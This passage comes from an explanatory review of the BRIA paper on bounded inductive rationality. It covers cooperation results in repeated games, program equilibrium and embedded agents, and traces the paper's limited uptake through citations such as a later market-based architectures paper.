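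Another result applies to players who don't even know which game they are playing. They use Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs and acting on it for a time before drawing again. A 2016 conference version of the work focused on this case. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that that version did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem.

These results are about a general kind of player, whereas the first half of Theorem 5 is about specially built pairs of players. But the strategies are only *limit-computable*, so no computer can carry them out exactly. A program can produce guesses that get closer and closer to the right answer, but it can never compute how close they are. The BRIA auction, by comparison, is an ordinary algorithm that needs barely more time than the hypotheses it runs.

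### Cooperation without concern for later rounds

Players who care about the future can cooperate because defecting today costs them something tomorrow. Suppose player 2 uses tit for tat, a strategy that cooperates in round 1 and afterwards repeats player 1's previous action. If player 1 cooperates forever, it gets 0.75 per round. If it always defects, it gets 1 once and 0.25 from then on. Let *δ* be the value today of a reward of 1 tomorrow. Scaled to an average per round, always defecting is worth

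(1 − *δ*) × 1 + *δ* × 0.25 = 1 − 0.75*δ*,

which is less than 0.75 when *δ* is above 1/3. A player who values tomorrow's reward at more than a third of today's does best to cooperate.

A BRIA against the same opponent learns to defect. Suppose one hypothesis always recommends defecting, and promises 1 after a round in which the agent cooperated and 0.25 after a round in which it defected. These are the rewards for defecting against tit for tat, so the hypothesis's promises are always accurate and the agent can reject it only finitely often. If the agent cooperates in a share *f* of rounds, its estimates must average at least 0.25 + 0.75*f*. Its rewards average only 0.25 + 0.5*f*, because cooperating lowers its reward in that round by 0.25. Since a BRIA must not overestimate its rewards, *f* must shrink to zero. The agent eventually averages 0.25 per round, although it could have had 0.75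 by cooperating.

So the threat that persuades a patient player has no effect on a BRIA. Two BRIAs can cooperate anyway because their shared schedule determines what they learn. If player 1 defected in an ordinary round, it would get 1, with no later consequences.

A known last round also affects the two kinds of cooperation differently. If patient players know that round 1,000 is the last, both defect in it because neither can be punished later. Their choices in round 999 then have no effect on round 1,000, so they defect in round 999 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The scheduled BRIAs would treat round 1,000 like any other, though their guarantees concern only the long run.

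By the folk theorem for repeated games, if the players are patient enough, the threat of retaliation can sustain as an equilibrium every outcome that gives each of them more than a certain minimum. In the usual version, the minimum is what a player can secure on average with a *random* strategy. That is 0.5 in matching pennies, so the split of 0.1 and 0.9 can't be an equilibrium in that version. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, random strategies don't help, so the minimum is 0.25 in both folk theorems.

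Neither theorem predicts which of the many possible outcomes the players will reach, and the forum post *infra bayesian haggling* criticises the repeated-game theorem for this. An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no other outcome would be better for one player without being worse for the other, and equilibria of repeated games need not be efficient. The post proposes a different concept, the "haggling equilibrium", which is typically efficient when there are two players. It also sketches why a certain learning algorithm would reach such equilibria, but describes its argument as informal and notes that nobody has yet stated even a rigorous conjecture.

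### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the name *program equilibrium* for a setting in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code, and the programs play a single round. Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. Both programs cooperate, and each player gets 0.75. A player who submits anything else gets at most 0.25, because the other program defects.

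Neither player therefore has a reason to switch, whereas either of the scheduled BRIAs would gain about 0.23 per round by always defecting.

But reading code well can be difficult. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), the host recalled a tournament in which many programs searched their opponent's code for a string that meant "I will cooperate with you". They cooperated if they found it and defected otherwise. He doubted that this quite makes sense, and an opponent could include the string and still defect. But he thought such simple checks can be better than nothing for a program that can't do much analysis.

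### Agents that predict their own actions

The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe come to cooperate by forming beliefs about themselves. An *embedded Bayesian agent* considers different "universes", each of which describes both the agent and its environment, whereas an ordinary Bayesian learner considers different environments and treats its own behaviour as separate. The embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its choice can count as evidence about what similar agents will do.

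When two copies of such an agent play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each reasons evidentially and expects the other to make the same choice. Each therefore expects 0.75 from cooperating and 0.25 from defecting, so both cooperate. Identical BRIAs need many rounds to reach this result, while an embedded agent that already has suitable beliefs can cooperate from the start.

The agents need not be exact copies or read each other's code. They can be similar because they share an origin, as two AI systems built on the same base model do, or because they separately developed similar solutions to the same task. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that an agent will expect some similarity if its initial beliefs favour universes with short descriptions. Suppose an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe. The description of a universe with two copies needs to include the program only once, whereas describing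 a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 1,000 bits more.

The paper's main convergence result concerns a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's strategy is the best one according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions are related to those of others. Embedded Bayesian agents that have a grain of truth converge to an approximate equilibrium of this kind. Under additional conditions, they approach an *embedded equilibrium*, which is based on how similar the agents really are. To supply the grain of truth, the paper proves that an idealised predictor, an alternative to reflective oracles, exists and can reason consistently about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

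Meulemans and colleagues also criticise learning rules based on Thorndike's law of effect. An agent that repeats what worked in the past assumes that its surroundings stay the same, but other learners keep changing. This criticism applies only partly to BRIAs, because a hypothesis can predict that the other player is about to change, adjust its promise and keep a good record. But it still considers only the current round's reward, whereas an embedded agent also plans for later rewards.

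In a subjective equilibrium, an agent's strategy must be best according to its beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong about actions it never takes. For example, an agent could keep defecting because it wrongly expects the other agent to answer cooperation with defection. This resembles the five-and-ten problem. BRIAs have to keep testing the promises they reject, but in the mostly defecting pair they never learn from those tests what reward mutual cooperation would bring.

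## How far the work has travelled

The BRIA paper appeared at a conference that several disciplines attend, but few people outside the authors' circle seem to have used it. Web searches found one independent paper that cites it, and that paper does not apply the definition of a BRIA or extend any of the theorems.

### From manuscript to proceedings

The work circulated for about two years before it reached print. The authors thank attendees of OptLearnMAS 2021, a workshop on optimisation and learning in multi-agent systems, for helpful discussions. By December 2022, a manuscript with the same title, dated 2021, was on Oesterheld's web page at Carnegie Mellon University. The results about games changed between versions, so early readers may not have seen the folk theorem.

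Oesterheld and colleagues published the final version on 11 July 2023 in *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science*, volume 379, pages 421 to 440. That volume contains the papers from the 2023 TARK conference. The 2017 paper on logical induction is in volume 251 of the same series.

TARK has met every two years since 1986. It brings together computer scientists, economists, philosophers and logicians who work on closely related problems about what rational agents know, what they believe about one another and how they should act.

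Reviewers for the TARK conference normally decide once, within a few months, and computer scientists treat an accepted paper as a finished publication. Economics journals often require several rounds of revision, which can take years, and economists give journal articles far more weight than conference papers when they hire and promote. With more rounds, reviewers might have caught the missing division in the paper's Definition 8, or its closing claim to have justified Nash equilibrium play.

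### What the paper offered new readers

Logical induction was developed at MIRI, and the 2017 paper dealt with belief. The 2023 paper had more to interest people who study games and markets. Conitzer, who co-wrote it, was already well known in computational economics, which studies games, auctions and voting using computer science. The paper also has a theorem about two-player games and compares its standard with regret minimisation, which bandit researchers and game theorists use.

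The paper also discusses bounded rationality, which economists have studied for decades. Much of that research aims to explain or improve *human* decisions, so it treats limits on computing power differently. For example, most people find it hard to divide 1 by 17, which a computer does instantly. Oesterheld and his co-authors consider much of this literature too different from their work to compare usefully.

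They find more common ground with *bounded optimality*, an idea that the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others developed in the 1990s. A program is boundedly optimal if no other program within the same computing limits would do better. The problem of choosing well then falls to the agent's designer, who has to find the best program. That is hard in general, and if the environment can predict the designer, the designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent. A BRIA is much easier to construct, because the auction works for any list of hypotheses that a program can produce, but it is only required to behave reasonably in the limit.

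The paper might have drawn more readers if it had covered two related subjects more fully. It mentions fictitious play and regret learning in games in one sentence, without a citation, and its 33 references do not include Kalai and Lehrer's theorem on Bayesian players. The references also omit Baum's Hayek Machine and the other early AI systems in which programs bid for control, although the BRIA auction closely resembles them.

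### A citation by two of the authors

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) proposes a research agenda on how advanced AI systems could come to cooperate. It cites the 2021 manuscript once, in a list of learning methods that lead to behaviour like that of evidential decision theory. The list gives examples of early work on agents that might cooperate with their own copies. The agenda uses none of the theory's definitions or theorems.

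The theory could have added something to the agenda's opening example, a version of the Traveler's Dilemma. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part. The quality of the service is the lower of the two. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service, plus 4 if its own part is worse, or plus 2 if the parts are equally good.

If both agents choose 7, each gets 9. But either could get 10 by choosing 6 instead, and an agent likewise gains by undercutting the other at every level above 0. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives them 2 each. Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms, including those that minimise regret, would converge to this outcome.

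BRIAs need not converge to it. Choosing 0 guarantees a payoff of 2, and any other choice could bring 0, so each player's pure maximin is 2. Once the payoffs are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, Theorem 5 shows that some pairs of BRIAs get arbitrarily close to 9 each. For two identical deterministic BRIAs, choosing 7 always pays 9, so by Theorem 3 they must learn to choose it in almost every round. But Theorem 5 also allows pairs that stay close to 2 each, so the theory does not show how to make agents that are not exact copies reach the better outcome.

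### An independent citation

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, argue for a return to AI systems that choose their actions through an internal market. ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.) The two researchers, from the University of Warwick, published their short paper in a track for speculative ideas at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. They discuss BRIAs alongside logical induction as models of bounded rationality, and note that the auction resembles the Hayek Machine and its relatives, a connection to earlier AI research that the BRIA paper had left out.

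The BRIA criterion has been interpreted as a precise form of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect the available information, so traders cannot reliably beat the market. The comparison is partly right. A BRIA can't forever reject a hypothesis whose promises hold up in its tests, much as an efficient market can't leave a reliable profit unclaimed. But in the cooperating pair from the folk theorem, either player would gain 0.25 by defecting in an ordinary round, and neither ever does. The criterion allows this because it rules out missed profits only where the agent's own tests would reveal them.

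Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also describe a market of their own, the *deep market*, which generalises the Hayek Machine. As in the BRIA auction, the highest bidder chooses the action and collects the reward, and nobody can bid more than they have. But the winner's payment goes to the previous winner, whereas in the BRIA auction nobody receives it.

This gives bidders a reason to plan ahead, which hypotheses in the BRIA auction lack. Suppose an action earns nothing now but makes a reward of 1 available in the next step. An honest hypothesis in the BRIA auction can promise only 0 for that action. In the deep market, a bidder who knows how to collect the reward might pay 0.9 for control of the next step. The bidder who took the first action receives that payment, and profits if it paid less than 0.9 for its own turn.

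The change also removes a safeguard against rich bidders that do nothing useful. A bidder that wins twice in a row pays its second bid to itself, so a rich bidder can keep control for free, whereas in the BRIA auction it would use up its wealth. To deal with this, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the current winner a small rent, a fixed share of its wealth in each step. At a rent of 1%, an idle bidder that starts with a wealth of 10 would have less than 1 left after about 230 steps.

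The BRIA proofs don't carry over to the deep market as they stand. The proof that the agent does not overestimate requires every winning bid to leave the market, but in the deep market those bids stay in circulation. The proof of coverage requires allowances that add up to infinity, but the description of the deep market mentions only some allowance for bidders as they join.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recognise that such proofs are missing and call precise theoretical results the field's most pressing need. Among other things, they propose generalising the coverage results for BRIAs and logical inductors by showing that a market gives the best policy a fair chance if the bidders start with suitable wealth, but they do not attempt the proof.

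Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also propose a *wide market*, in which bidders trade many separate goods instead of control over the whole situation. A bidder could then specialise in, say, iron ore and ignore everything else. But goods can complement or replace one another, so the market has to find prices for all of them together, which is often intractable. The BRIA auction is fast because it sells only one thing per round. For the wide market, they assume that a method of finding the prices is available.

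### Implementations and uptake in economics

The BRIA paper ends with several questions, including whether the theory can help people build better real-world systems. A web search found no implementations of BRIAs. Oesterheld did tell Filan about his own experiments with agents that were not exact copies.

Searches for citing works found none in economics journals either. These empty results are weak evidence that no such work exists, because a search for BRIAs by name also missed the paper from Warwick and could have missed others.

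The practical problems that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh see in market algorithms would also affect a BRIA. Going through a long list of simple programs is less efficient than the usual way of training neural networks, which calculates how to adjust each part of the network to reduce its errors. A market has to store many more programs than it uses. For a BRIA, a long list also delays the first tests of the later hypotheses.

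One suggested remedy is to let each bidder improve itself by ordinary training. Another is to use language models as the bidders. Each model would bid for the right to add a step to a chain of reasoning, and human feedback would determine the final reward. With capable bidders, the list could be short. But the BRIA theorems about efficiently computable hypotheses would not apply to a short list, because they require the list to include every hypothesis computable within the time limit.

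The two researchers also planned to release a Python library for market algorithms in general, which could make the BRIA auction easy to try out.

### What the authors did next

Oesterheld and Conitzer continued to work together, mostly on other questions. ML Anthology's author page *Oesterheld, Caspar* lists twelve of Oesterheld's conference papers from 2021 to 2025. None of the titles mentions BRIAs or bounded inductive rationality, though the papers may still draw on the theory. Conitzer co-authored all four papers from 2024 and 2025, whose subjects include games with forgetful players and programs that simulate one another. Demski co-authored none of the twelve.

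The paper closest in subject is *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (2023), on cooperation between agents that resemble each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld list an earlier version of it next to the BRIA manuscript. It deals with how similar two agents must be to cooperate, a question that Oesterheld found hard to answer for BRIAs.

Oesterheld has since completed his doctorate and joined Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the undated MATS profile *Caspar Oesterheld*, he works there on improving how AI models reason about questions whose answers nobody can verify and where argument is the best way to make progress. He has done much of this work with the AI company Anthropic. A BRIA, by contrast, can judge advice only by the reward it observes after every choice.

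Oesterheld's new subject continues an older interest. In 2023, he told Filan that the problems he usually thinks about are more conceptual than well-defined technical ones, so an AI system might not simply produce the right answer when asked. MATS, a programme that matches new AI safety researchers with mentors, still lists agent foundations among his areas of focus. The BRIA theory belongs to that field.

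### A bridge or an isolated paper

The 2023 paper connects separate fields, and its authors presented it where economists could hear about it. But there is little evidence that researchers in those fields have used it.

Even the independent citation comes from computer scientists, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, who were already reading work from the community in which logical induction and the BRIA theory developed. They take one of their goals for market algorithms from a 2024 post by Demski on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Other research on cooperation between copies has built on different foundations. For example, Meulemans and colleagues base some of their main proofs on earlier work about reflective oracles.

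A few researchers have noticed the BRIA paper, but so far it does not seem to have started a shared line of research. It appeared little more than three years ago, however, which is a short time in theoretical work. Logical induction had been in print for six years when the BRIA paper built on it.
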